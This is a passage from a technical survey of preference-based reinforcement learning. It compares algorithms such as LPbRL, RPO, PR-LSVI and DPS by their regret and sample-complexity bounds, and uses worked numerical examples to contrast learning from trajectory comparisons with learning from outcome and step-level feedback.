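A learner can avoid repeating the same comparison by working out which pair it knows least about. Pacchiano and colleagues do this in an algorithm called LPbRL. Let x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′) be the difference in features between the two trajectories in a comparison. The learner adds up these differences in a matrix,

V = λI + Σ xxᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Its uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

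u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

If x has length 1 and the learner has already made n comparisons in exactly that direction, u(x) is 1/√(n + λ), so it shrinks like an ordinary standard error. Each round of LPbRL then has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ to all answers so far by logistic regression.
2. List every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the fit.
3. From this list, pick the two policies whose expected features differ by the x with the largest u(x).
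4. Run both policies and have the rater compare the trajectories.

Regret stays low because both policies come from a list that shrinks towards the best one. The learner also doesn't need to repeat measurements, since each answer improves its estimate of the same d weights.

In the two-step example, let the two features record whether the learner went right at the first and second steps, respectively. Suppose the rater has already compared RR with LL 100 times, and λ = 1.

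| Pair | Difference in features x | Uncertainty u(x) |
|---|---|---|
| RR against LL | (1, 1) | 0.10 |
| RL against LL | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| RL against LR | (1, −1) | 1.41 |

The learner has the combined reward of the two right moves but not each move's share. If all four trajectories are still candidates, LPbRL therefore compares RL with LR. The rater will pick each about half the time, which shows that the two moves are equally valuable.

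With known transitions, the regret is of order κd√K after K rounds. Apart from κ, this nearly matches the lower bound of order d√K for linear bandits. With unknown transitions, the regret has additional terms that depend on the number of states and actions.

### Why the best pair is hard to find

LPbRL is not practical, because nobody knows an efficient way to carry out its third step. Ordinary planning can work backwards from the last time step because the return is a sum over time steps, so the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the learner got there. The uncertainty u(x) is not a sum over time steps, so planning backwards doesn't work for it.

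In the example, suppose LL is the comparison trajectory and the learner wants the most informative alternative. Both first moves lead to the same second state, but the best action there depends on the first move. After R, going left gives an uncertainty of 0.71 and going right gives 0.10. After L, going left gives 0 and going right gives 0.71. The learner therefore can't plan backwards. With two steps it can check all four trajectories, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with H.

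Schlaginhaufen and colleagues explain that the task amounts to maximizing a convex function over all achievable visit frequencies, which is NP-hard in general. It is intractable even in tabular environments with known transitions. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, note that the list of candidate policies can also be exponentially long.

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that gathers informative trajectories without any knowledge of the reward and collects the rater's comparisons afterwards, so the same trajectories can be used to learn several reward functions. This requires fewer comparisons than LPbRL, but choosing the trajectories involves the same intractable maximization.

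### Drawing rewards at random

The learner can avoid this problem by drawing a random weight vector θ̃ from a normal distribution whose spread is proportional to V⁻¹, so that it varies most in the directions the learner knows least about. Each draw defines an ordinary reward function, so ordinary planning works. In the example, the rewards drawn for the two right moves have nearly the correct total but differ widely from each other. Some draws make RL look best and others LR, so the learner ends up comparing these two without calculating that they are the most informative pair.

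Wu and Sun's algorithm, PR-LSVI, is designed for environments in which both rewards and transitions are linear in the features. It adds noise to the estimated reward weights and to the estimated value of future states, and it compares a trajectory from the newest policy with one from the previous policy. Wu and Sun recommend this over comparing two trajectories from the same policy, as in Christiano's experiments, because those trajectories become nearly identical once the policy converges.

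This algorithm was the first for this problem with both a polynomial running time and a worst-case regret bound that grows more slowly than K. But the bound is far too loose to be useful. One of its terms is d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³, where γ is at least √κ. With d = 10 and H = 5, this term is about 4 × 10¹⁵, so the bound is worse than the trivial one for the first 400 trillion rounds.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), described earlier, draws rewards around its current estimate when the goal is low regret and around zero when the goal is pure exploration. It plans with an "oracle", a subroutine that returns a near-optimal policy for any reward function it receives. The oracle can be any suitable reinforcement-learning algorithm, so RPO does not have to assume that transitions are linear.

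The proof relies on the randomly drawn reward being optimistic often enough. In each round, with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%, the estimated improvement under the drawn reward is at least as large as under the most optimistic plausible reward. This makes the regret only a constant factor larger than if the learner calculated the most optimistic reward every round. The draws also have to be more spread out than the plausible set, which multiplies the regret by √d.

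When RPO is run to minimize regret, its regret over K rounds is of order √(κd³K). For pure exploration, it averages its reward estimates over all K rounds and outputs a near-optimal policy for the average. That policy's value falls short of the optimum by order √(κd³/K), so finding an ε-optimal policy takes about κd³/ε² rounds.

Averaging the policies of the low-regret version also gives a shortfall of √(κd³/K), so the two versions give the same rate for the output policy. Pure exploration has the advantage that it outputs one policy instead of a mixture, but the bounds don't show that it learns faster. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm could provide both guarantees.

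The figures here use d = 10, H = 5, ε = 0.5 and κ = 150, and leave out constants. With these values, κd³/ε² is about 600,000 comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give κ²d³/ε² for P2R, which is 90 million. The corresponding term for the reward-agnostic method is κ²d²/ε², or 9 million, in addition to its exploration.

These counts leave out the episodes that the oracle uses. RPO calls the oracle in every round and requires an accuracy of 1/√K. In a tabular environment, an oracle that starts afresh each time needs on the order of H³SA·K episodes per call, or H³SA·K² in total. Since K grows like 1/ε², the total grows like 1/ε⁴, whereas P2R's grows only like 1/ε² in a tabular environment. An oracle that explores once and then plans for any reward would avoid the 1/ε⁴ growth, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that practical implementations usually rely on policy optimization, which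 doesn't work that way. RPO is therefore the better choice when comparisons are hard to collect and episodes are easy to simulate, and P2R is better when episodes are hard to collect.

### Consulting the rater less often

Many comparisons add little because the learner can already predict the returns well. Before each one, PR-LSVI draws pairs of reward functions and checks how much they disagree, on average, about the difference between the two trajectories' returns. It asks the rater only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold η. With η = K^(−b), for some b up to 1/2, the regret grows like K^(1−b) and the number of comparisons like K^(2b). No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in its dependence on K.

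Over a million rounds, b = 1/2 gives a regret of about 1,000 and up to a million comparisons, ignoring other factors. With b = 1/4, the regret is about 32,000, but a thousand comparisons are enough. But if only the final policy matters, the threshold doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed in these bounds. A regret of 32,000 over a million rounds is an average shortfall of about 0.03 per round. A learner that ran for a thousand rounds and requested a comparison in every round would reach the same average with the same number of comparisons. In general, an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons for any b.

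Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' second algorithm, LRPO-OD, saves the rater's time in two other ways. The first is to ask for comparisons in batches. The learner keeps running pairs of trajectories without feedback until the determinant of V, a measure of how much information the pairs would provide, has grown by a factor of 1 + C. The rater then answers, and the learner refits its reward. With d = 10, H = 5 and C = 1, 10,000 rounds need at most about 150 batches, and the regret bound rises by a factor of only √2. Several raters can work on a batch at once, whereas RPO must wait for each answer before continuing.

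The second is to choose which pairs in the batch are worth asking about, using D-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that maximizes the determinant of V. One more comparison changes it by a simple factor:

det(V + xxᵀ) = det V · (1 + u(x)²).

In the example with 100 comparisons of RR and LL, comparing RL with LR triples the determinant, while comparing RR with LL once more raises it by 1%. Tripling it by comparing only RR with LL would take 201 more comparisons. LRPO-OD repeatedly picks the pair with the largest u(x), and may pick the same pair several times. It stops when the determinant reaches the value it would have if the rater had compared every pair once. Picking the pair is easy because the learner searches a finite list of trajectories it has already run, rather than all possible policies. In the worst case, this selection saves no comparisons, since any algorithm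 with √K regret needs on the order of K comparisons in some environments.

The team tested all versions on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The task's built-in reward function generated the answers to the comparisons. Over 30 rounds with five pairs each, RPO used at most 150 comparisons and performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which used 4,915,200 reward values. Of the three low-regret versions, LRPO-OD did best and needed significantly fewer comparisons. In the pure-exploration runs, the policies performed badly during training, as expected, but the final ones were competitive.

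The two totals measure different things, because a reward value covers one step and a comparison covers two trajectories of 150 steps each. The 150 comparisons therefore covered 45,000 steps. In each round, RPO also ran the oracle for 30 updates of PPO, a standard policy-optimization algorithm. The baseline's total is the product of 24, 4,096 and 50. If the 50 is its number of PPO updates, RPO used 18 times as many updates, and presumably about 18 times as much simulated experience. The experiment used an easy task, balancing a pole, and involved no people.

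Experimental design can also select which outputs of a generative model users compare. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025), the user chooses among several unfinished outputs, for example between prompts that begin "A painting of" and "A photo of". The theoretical analysis mainly uses a simpler feedback model, in which the user compares the individual states the outputs have reached at each step.

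### Rewards that are not linear

How well a linear model can represent the reward depends on its features. Pavlovic and colleagues replace the fixed features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, so that the learner can represent any sufficiently smooth reward. Their algorithm, PROSTO, fits the reward by kernel logistic regression and adds a random smooth function that varies most where the learner has little information. It draws two such functions per round, one for each policy. The learner observes transitions one step at a time, so it can account for uncertainty about them with an ordinary exploration bonus for each state and action.

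PROSTO runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee weakens quickly for less smooth functions. The guarantee needs about 1/ε⁶ episodes when the smoothness equals the number of dimensions, as in the earlier case, and about 1/ε¹² when the smoothness is only half the number of dimensions. In the 1/ε⁶ case, the regret bound also has a factor of κ. Converting the bound to episodes raises κ to the sixth power, which is more than ten trillion at H = 5. Pavlovic and colleagues don't know whether these rates are optimal. With numerical rewards, the best methods divide the space into small regions and learn each one separately. This doesn't work for comparisons of trajectories, because one trajectory crosses many regions and the learner can't tell in advance which ones.

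*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks and searches directly for informative trajectories. The learner trains several models each of the reward, the transitions and the long-term value, and uses disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. It simulates many action sequences, scores each by its predicted return plus its uncertainty, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence. After using up its comparison budget, it switches to a policy trained on the learned reward.

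On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over a million steps of training, compared with 62.6% for the same system without any use of uncertainty and about 61% for two methods that don't learn a model of the environment. These averages depend on how fast a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end. Leaving uncertainty about the reward out of the planning lowered UBP2's average surprisingly little, to 75.5%. Leaving out uncertainty about the transitions lowered it to 69.8%, and choosing comparisons without regard to predicted reward and uncertainty lowered it to 69.3%.

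One possible reason is that UBP2 adds up the reward uncertainty of each step. This makes planning easier, but it can overstate the uncertainty about a trajectory's return when the feedback concerns whole trajectories. In the two-step example, the learner is unsure about each right move by 0.71, so UBP2 would give RR a total uncertainty of 1.42, although the learner knows the return of RR to within 0.10.

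Nabail and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, provided the errors in the value estimates do too. The proof assumes well-calibrated uncertainty and a planner that always finds the best plan, so it doesn't address the computational problem that makes LPbRL impractical. They acknowledge that the theory could make the role of preference learning more explicit, and κ doesn't appear in the bound.

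### Reading the guarantees side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. "Mixture" means that the guarantee for the output policy comes from averaging all the policies the learner ran.

| Method | Main assumptions | Regret after K rounds | Output policy | Comparisons | Practical to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2R | Known reward class of dimension d; base algorithm tolerates reward errors up to g | No bound | ε-optimal after the base algorithm's usual number of episodes | κ²d²/g² | If the base algorithm is |
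| LPbRL | Returns linear in d features; finite states and actions | κd√K + H²√(SAdK) + H^(3/2)S√(AdK) | Mixture | K | No |
| Reward-agnostic design | Returns linear in d features | No bound | ε-optimal after (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² rounds | After exploration | No |
| PR-LSVI | Rewards and transitions linear in d features | d³H^(5/2)γ√K + η√d·K + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ | Mixture | At most K; d⁴γ⁴/η² with threshold η | Yes |
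| RPO | Rewards linear in d features; planning oracle | √(κd³K) | ε-optimal after κd³/ε² rounds | K, or fewer with selection | If the oracle is |
| PROSTO | Smooth rewards and transitions | κ·K^(1−a) times a power of H; a < 1/2 depends on smoothness | Mixture | K | Yes |
| UBP2 | Calibrated models; perfect planner | Slower than K | Mixture | Fixed budget | Only with an approximate planner |

The papers scale rewards differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues assume that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so κ covers return differences up to H. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector and of each step's feature vector. If both limits are 1, a step's reward can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and κ covers differences up to 2H. At H = 5 this κ is about 22,000 instead of 150, and its square root is 148. The factor √κ in one paper can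 therefore be about as large as κ in another. With the larger κ, RPO's 600,000 comparisons would become 88 million, about the same as for P2R. If rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, a learner might be able to use the smaller κ, but the theorem as stated doesn't allow for this.

A bound can also depend on the horizon H without H appearing in it. In Pacchiano and colleagues' theorem for known transitions, a constant B limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector, and B usually grows in proportion to H. Their definition of κ covers vectors of length up to B, although the difference between two feature vectors can be as long as 2B. The bounds in their abstract omit κ. Wu and Sun scale each trajectory's features to length at most 1, which can make the weights H times larger. They also add the two policies' shortfalls in each round instead of averaging them, which doubles the regret.

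Scaling all returns to lie between 0 and 1 while keeping the logistic link would reduce κ to about 5 for any horizon. But this assumes that the rater prefers the best possible trajectory to the worst only 73% of the time. If a real rater does so 99.3% of the time, the two returns differ by 5 on the logistic scale, and κ is 150 again.

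## What is lost when only the whole trajectory is judged?

Comparisons of trajectories don't show when rewards were earned or how large they were, and κ measures only what is lost by not knowing their size. To measure what is lost by not knowing their timing, theorists study a learner that receives one number at the end of each episode. This number may be noisy, but on average it equals the return. They call this outcome feedback, and they call a reward at every step process feedback.

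### Credit assignment

A learner that sees only the total reward has to work out which actions earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. Wrong answers are harmless if they amount to potential shaping, but the learner can't rule out the harmful ones until it has tried the right trajectories. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two steps. The first action makes no difference, and the second is either a or b. The learner considers two reward functions, X and Y.

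| Second action | Return under X | Return under Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.38 = 0.38 |
| b | 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39 | 0 + 0.39 = 0.39 |

Suppose X is correct and the learner has only taken b. Every episode has returned 0.39, which fits both functions, but the two functions give different best actions. With noiseless process feedback, a single episode ending in b would have shown which function is correct, because the learner would have seen 0.20 and 0.19. With outcome feedback, the learner has to try a, and one noiseless return of 0.40 is then enough to tell the functions apart.

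With comparisons, the learner also has to try a. A Bradley–Terry rater picks a over b 50.25% of the time if X is correct and 49.75% of the time if Y is, and telling these apart with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 answers. If each outcome were instead a success or a failure, with a success probability equal to the return, about 6,500 trials of a would be enough, so noise alone doesn't explain the larger number.

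### Why fitting the reward first can fail

Chen and colleagues prove that an obvious way to use outcome feedback can fail forever. The method fits a reward function to the observed returns and passes it to an ordinary algorithm that explores optimistically. In their example, the learner also has a list of candidate value functions, which estimate the best return still obtainable after each action. One of them greatly overestimates this return, giving 0.59 from the start and ranking b highest.

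The learner follows the value function that predicts 0.59, takes b and gets 0.39. X and Y still fit the data equally well, and in the worst case the fitting procedure picks Y. Under Y's step rewards, the value functions that rank a highest are at least as inconsistent with the data as the one that predicts 0.59. So whenever the learner keeps one of them as plausible, it also keeps the one that predicts 0.59, and follows that one. It never tries a, and its shortfall stays at 0.01.

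The remedy is to choose the reward function r and the value function f together. Each round of Chen and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

1. Find the pair (f, r) that maximizes λ·f(s₁) − E₁ − E₂. Here f(s₁) is the return that f promises from the start, and λ sets the weight on optimism. E₁ measures how far f(s, a) is from r(s, a) plus the best value of f in the next state. E₂ is the squared error of r's predicted returns.
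2. Let π be the policy that always takes the action with the highest value of f.
3. Run H episodes. In episode h, follow π for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, and record the return.

After the last round, the learner outputs the mixture of all the policies π.

In the example, suppose the reference policy also takes b. The promise of 0.59 now incurs a penalty that grows with every episode, because it is inconsistent with returns of 0.39 under either reward function. Eventually only two pairs of reward function and promise fit perfectly, X with 0.40 and Y with 0.39. The learner is optimistic, so it chooses X, which has the higher promise, and tries a. If Y had been correct, the learner would have got 0.38 and dropped X.

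The third step handles credit assignment by switching to the reference policy at different points. Episodes that switch one step apart differ in return, on average, by what π contributes at that step. If r predicts the returns well for every switching point, its remaining errors on single steps must be nearly a potential shaping term, so they cancel over a trajectory.

### Coverability

How many episodes this takes depends on how different the places are that different policies visit. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a. The coverability of an environment is

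C_cov = min over μ of the largest value of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where the largest value is over all steps h, policies π and state-action pairs, and μ_h can be any distribution over the pairs at step h. If C_cov is 10, some fixed distribution exists such that no policy visits any pair more than ten times as often as the distribution does.

In a tabular environment, C_cov is at most SA, because μ can be uniform. If actions have no influence on the states, C_cov is at most A, however many states there are. For language models, each possible reply has some policy that always writes it, so C_cov is as large as the number of possible replies unless the learner considers only a limited class of policies.

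For returns between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy within about C_cov·H³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and a factor d. This factor measures the complexity of the candidate functions and is roughly their number of parameters. The bound is about H times that of GOLF, a comparable algorithm for process feedback, so losing the step rewards makes learning only a little less efficient if C_cov is moderate.

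The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the true reward and value functions, and that another class of functions can represent the result of updating any value function with any candidate reward. It does not cover computing time, and the first step of each round is in general a hard optimization problem. When transitions are deterministic, as they are when a model writes text, Chen and colleagues can simplify the algorithm. The learner then needs no separate reward function, because subtracting the best value in the next state from f(s, a) gives one. It runs one episode per round, and the bound has H⁴ instead of H³ and a slightly larger version of C_cov.

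### From a number to a comparison

To learn from comparisons, the algorithm pairs each episode with one from the reference policy and replaces the squared error with the logistic loss. Since the rater's answers reveal only differences, the learner is optimistic about its advantage over the reference policy rather than its return. Chen and colleagues again get the order C_cov·H³/ε² and describe the statistical efficiency as equivalent.

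This is true of the dependence on ε, H and C_cov, but the bound leaves out a constant that depends on the rater. The rater prefers τ to τ′ with probability σ(β(r(τ) − r(τ′))), where β sets how sharply it distinguishes returns between 0 and 1. In the proof, the constant is

C_β = 4e^(2β)/β²,

and it multiplies the number of comparisons. It is about 30 at β = 1, where it is smallest, 3,500 at β = 5 and 19 million at β = 10. A small β makes the rater nearly random, and a large β makes the link function flat for unequal pairs. If each step's reward can be as large as 1 on the logistic scale, as in most of the earlier examples, then β = H. In that case C_β is κ² in another form, apart from a constant factor and the rescaling of returns.

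With S = 10, A = 4, H = 5, d = SA = 40 and an accuracy of a tenth of the range of returns, the bound is 20 million episodes for outcome feedback and 70 billion for comparisons with β = 5. Both bounds are loose because they have to hold for any class of functions, but the ratio between them comes entirely from using comparisons instead of numerical outcomes. Part of this gap may be avoidable, since this algorithm, like P2R, compares everything with a fixed reference.

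### A clue that the total hides

Chen and colleagues also construct a class of problems in which losing the step rewards is disastrous. The learner's first action is to choose one of N directions, which are unit vectors in d dimensions. One of them, v, is the hidden target. The next state records the chosen direction a, and the second action doesn't matter. With ⟨a, v⟩ for the inner product, which is 1 if a = v and at most 2/3 for every other direction, the rewards are

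- step 1: (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + max(⟨a, v⟩ − 2/3, 0)) / 3
- step 2: (1 − ⟨a, v⟩) / 3

| ⟨a, v⟩ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

The reward at step 2 measures how close the learner's guess was and is linear in v, so a standard method for linear bandits finds a good direction in about d²/ε² episodes. In the return, the two linear parts cancel. Every wrong direction returns 2/3 on average, so the learner can only try one after another until it finds v. In d dimensions there is room for about 1.5^(d/2) such directions, which is 640 million for d = 100 and 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200. With process feedback at ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 1 million episodes for d = 100 and 4 million for d = 200.

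This doesn't contradict the guarantee based on coverability, because C_cov is at least N here. The learner can exploit the simple form of the rewards, instead of covering every direction, only with process feedback. The construction depends on the maximum in the step 1 reward. If both rewards were linear in the same d features, the return would be linear too, and the methods of the previous section would work with a number of comparisons polynomial in d.

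Chen and colleagues state the lower bound for numerical outcomes, but it also holds for comparisons. If neither trajectory in a pair starts with v, their returns are equal and the rater chooses each with probability 1/2, whatever the link function. The answers therefore contain no information about v until v appears in a pair. K comparisons cover at most 2K directions, so if v is equally likely to be any of the N, the learner has tried it with probability at most 2K/N and otherwise can only guess. To succeed with probability 3/4, it needs about 3N/8 comparisons, which is still exponential in d. A Bradley–Terry rater makes this worse, because at β = 1 it prefers v to a wrong direction only 53% of the time, and the learner could easily overlook v when it does appear.

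The difficulty would disappear if the rater compared only the second steps, because those rewards are linear in v. Learning takes exponentially many judgements because the rater judges the total reward, whether by scoring one trajectory or by choosing between two.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, someone has already collected n trajectories with a behaviour policy μ, and the learner can't run any more. What it can learn about another policy π depends on how well the data cover π. The usual measure is

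C_sa(π) = the largest value of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a).

Covering whole trajectories is much harder than covering state-action pairs. Suppose every policy passes through the same 20 states, and μ chooses between two actions in each with equal probability. Then C_sa is at most 2, but μ produces any particular trajectory only about once in a million episodes. Since outcome feedback labels whole trajectories, learning from it seemed likely to require this stronger coverage.

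*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that it doesn't, using a simple procedure. The learner splits the data in half, fits step rewards to the returns in one half by least squares, and uses them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half. It then runs any offline algorithm designed for process feedback. With returns between 0 and 1, this adds an error of order H^(3/2)·√(C_sa/n), where C_sa is now the largest value over all policies the learner might output.

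Errors in the fitted rewards can cancel in the data but not under a new policy. For example, the rewards might be 0.5 too high early in an episode and 0.5 too low later, and a new policy might combine the early part of one trajectory with the late part of another. But what follows a state doesn't depend on how the learner got there, so if μ often visits a state, the data already contain many combinations of routes into it and routes out of it. The total error can be small in all of them only if the early error is nearly the same for every route in and the late error nearly cancels it for every route out. The errors then also nearly cancel for a new policy that combines these routes differently.

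The argument requires that different routes can lead to the same state. This cannot happen in a language model that treats each token as an action, because its state contains the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C_sa then essentially becomes the coverage of whole trajectories, so their improvement applies to settings such as robotics rather than to token-by-token text generation.

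For comparisons, the error bound gains a factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return on the logistic scale. The amount of data needed grows with the square of this factor, and that square is 12 billion at V = 5. Jia and colleagues call exponential dependence on V a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model. This is plausible for a fixed dataset, which may contain few close comparisons, but SE-POPO's guarantee makes it less convincing for a learner that can choose its pairs.

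Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, require only that the data cover the best policy. In each round, their pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, finds a reward function and a value function that fit the data but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with μ. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still have high values, and finally outputs the mixture of all its policies. With returns between 0 and H, it needs about H⁴·C_sa(π*)/ε² trajectories, and no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in the worst case. The corresponding lower bound for process feedback is H³/ε², so Ren and Xie conclude that outcome feedback increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of H.

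The number of extra trajectories needed when only the whole trajectory is judged depends on how noisy the labels are. The lower bound allows any label between 0 and H with the right average, so the label's variance can be of order H². If the label were the sum of H step rewards with independent noise, its variance would be of order H, and the same kind of problem would need only about H³/ε² trajectories.

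Ren and Xie's version for comparisons replaces the squared error with the logistic loss and keeps the same dependence on H and C_sa(π*), "up to preference-model constants". Those constants describe how informative comparisons are when returns range from 0 to H. A factor like κ, which grows with H, would therefore be in the constants, not the stated rate.

All these guarantees assume that the return is a sum. But many tasks, such as writing a proof, succeed only if every step does. Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C_sa(π*) is at most 2. The problem is like learning to open a lock with H switches from a dataset of random attempts, nearly all of which fail without showing which switches were wrong. For H = 30, getting the expected shortfall below 1/8 takes at least 268 million attempts. Comparisons don't help, because two failed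 attempts are tied. If the learner could see which steps succeeded, one attempt would reveal the correct setting of every switch.

### Assigning credit by experiment

A learner that can restart from any state doesn't have to infer step rewards from totals. It can take action a in state s, follow a fixed policy μ to the end, and observe the outcome. Averaging the outcomes of repeated trials gives an estimate of Q(s, a), the expected return from that point on. Subtracting the average value of the state under μ gives the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than what μ would do on average. Developers of language models use estimates of both Q and the advantage as artificial step rewards for reasoning.

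Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing the sum of μ's advantages along a trajectory gives the best policy, but maximizing the sum of its Q-values may not. The advantages along a policy's trajectories add up, on average, to the difference between its value and that of μ. Summing Q-values, however, counts later rewards more than once. Suppose one first move earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing immediately and 0.8 at the second step. Their Q-values sum to 1 + 0 = 1 and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so a learner that maximizes this sum picks the worse move. If μ chooses between the moves with equal probability, their advantages are 0.1 and −0.1, so a learner that maximizes advantages picks the better one.

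PPS applies the same idea to comparisons. Without restarts, a Bayesian learner can divide the credit according to its prior, as in the posterior-sampling method of Novoseller and colleagues.

### Which loss is larger?

Feedback on parts of a trajectory shows how the two losses interact. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode into m equal segments. For each segment, the learner sees either a noisy sum of its rewards or a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability σ(sum). The yes-or-no answer is like a comparison with a segment whose return is known to be zero.

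With sums, the best achievable regret over K episodes is about d√(HK) for any m, so a learner with one number per episode does almost as well as one with a number at every step. With yes-or-no answers and known transitions, the regret is at least of order

exp(H·r_max/(2m)) · d√(Km),

where rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm comes close to this. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) found the same contrast in tabular environments. For H = 10 and r_max = 1, the regret bound converts into the following requirements for an average shortfall of ε, in units of d²/ε²:

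| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | Episodes | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 300 | 590 |
| 5 | 2 | 37 | 180 |
| 10 | 1 | 27 | 270 |

Judging halves instead of whole trajectories reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of 37. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which keeps the answers on the steep part of the logistic curve. Beyond a certain point, cutting further reduces the number of episodes needed but not the number of answers. Compared with using equal segments, choosing the cuts according to what happens in the episode improved Liu and colleagues' bound by at most logarithmic factors.

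When the return is a sum and either the features are linear or the data cover the relevant states, replacing totals with choices usually loses more than replacing step rewards with totals. The loss from using totals is a factor of about H or less, while the further loss from using choices can be exponential in the range of returns. If that range is only 1 or 2 on the logistic scale, C_β is between 30 and 55, and the two losses are about equal for episodes of a few dozen steps.

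Losing step rewards is the main problem when the total hides useful information, as in the problem with the hidden direction, or when one failure ruins the whole trajectory. In those cases, an exact numerical score for each trajectory would not help much, and the learner needs feedback on individual steps. Whether a rater can give that feedback depends on the task. Christiano's contractors could judge short clips, but a clarifying question in a conversation may seem like a waste of time until the rater sees the answer that follows.

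## How can existing comparisons be combined with new ones?

Developers of generative models often have many comparisons of older models' outputs, made by raters of varying skill, before they first run a new policy. Ignoring these comparisons wastes information, but a learner also needs new ones to learn about behaviour the older models never showed. Bayesian methods use old and new comparisons in the same way, updating the learner's beliefs with the old ones before the first episode and then with each new one as it arrives.

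### Acting on a random draw

Posterior sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple way to act on such beliefs. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. In each episode, it draws one environment from this distribution, runs the best policy for that environment, and updates the distribution (the posterior) with what it observes. A policy's chance of being run therefore equals its probability of being the best one under the current distribution. The draws vary while the distribution is broad, so the learner tries many policies at first and settles on one as the distribution narrows.

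The learner can easily update its beliefs about transitions because it sees every state. For each state-action pair, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to a count for each possible next state. Suppose the learner starts with a count of one each for states X and Y, and the action then leads to X seven times and to Y three times. Its draws of the probability of X will average 8/12, or 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 visits to X and 300 to Y, the standard deviation is 0.014.

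Beliefs about rewards are harder to update, since one answer concerns two whole trajectories. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with Bayesian linear regression. Their algorithm, DPS, repeats four steps:

1. Draw two environments independently from the current beliefs, each with its own transitions and rewards.
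2. Compute the best policy for each.
3. Run both policies and have the rater compare the trajectories.
4. Update the beliefs about transitions and rewards.

For the regression, let x be the difference between the two trajectories' visit counts, and let y be 1/2 if the rater prefers the first trajectory and −1/2 otherwise. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yx, where M = I + Σ xxᵀ,

and the draws come from a normal distribution around r̂ whose covariance is proportional to M⁻¹.

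In the two-step example, suppose the learner knows that left moves earn no reward, so x only has to record right moves. If the rater prefers RR to LL, each right move gets an estimate of 0.17, because nothing distinguishes them. If the rater then prefers RR to RL, which differ only in the second move, the estimates become 0.10 for the first move and 0.30 for the second. The first estimate falls because the second move now accounts for more of the preference for RR over LL.

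### What DPS guarantees

Novoseller and colleagues assume a linear link function and prove that the regret of DPS eventually grows at a rate of S√(2AT log A), where T is the number of steps and the regret adds up both policies' shortfalls. The proof weighs regret against information. In each round, it divides the square of one policy's expected shortfall by the information that the round provides about which policy is best. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, the learner can only lose much in rounds where it also learns much. The total it can learn is limited, since there are at most A^(SH) deterministic policies. That policy's regret over K rounds is therefore at most

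√(Γ · SH log A · K).

Novoseller and colleagues show that Γ is at most SA/2 once the learner knows the transitions. Substituting this bound for Γ and doubling the result, because there are two policies, gives the rate.

With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5, this rate would reduce the average shortfall to a tenth of the range of returns after about a million comparisons. But the guarantee is asymptotic, because it holds only once the beliefs about transitions have converged, and it doesn't specify when the rate begins to apply.

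In simulations, DPS learned quickly. Novoseller's team ran each method 100 times on three tasks. RiverSwim has six states, with a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that takes persistence to reach. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The third task used random environments with ten states and five actions. DPS clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with posterior sampling that was given every reward. In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did better with somewhat noisy answers than with nearly noiseless ones, because the noise helped the learner move on from the small reward. Replacing the linear regression with Gaussian processes often worked best, though the guarantee doesn't cover that version.

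### Why identification needs a challenger

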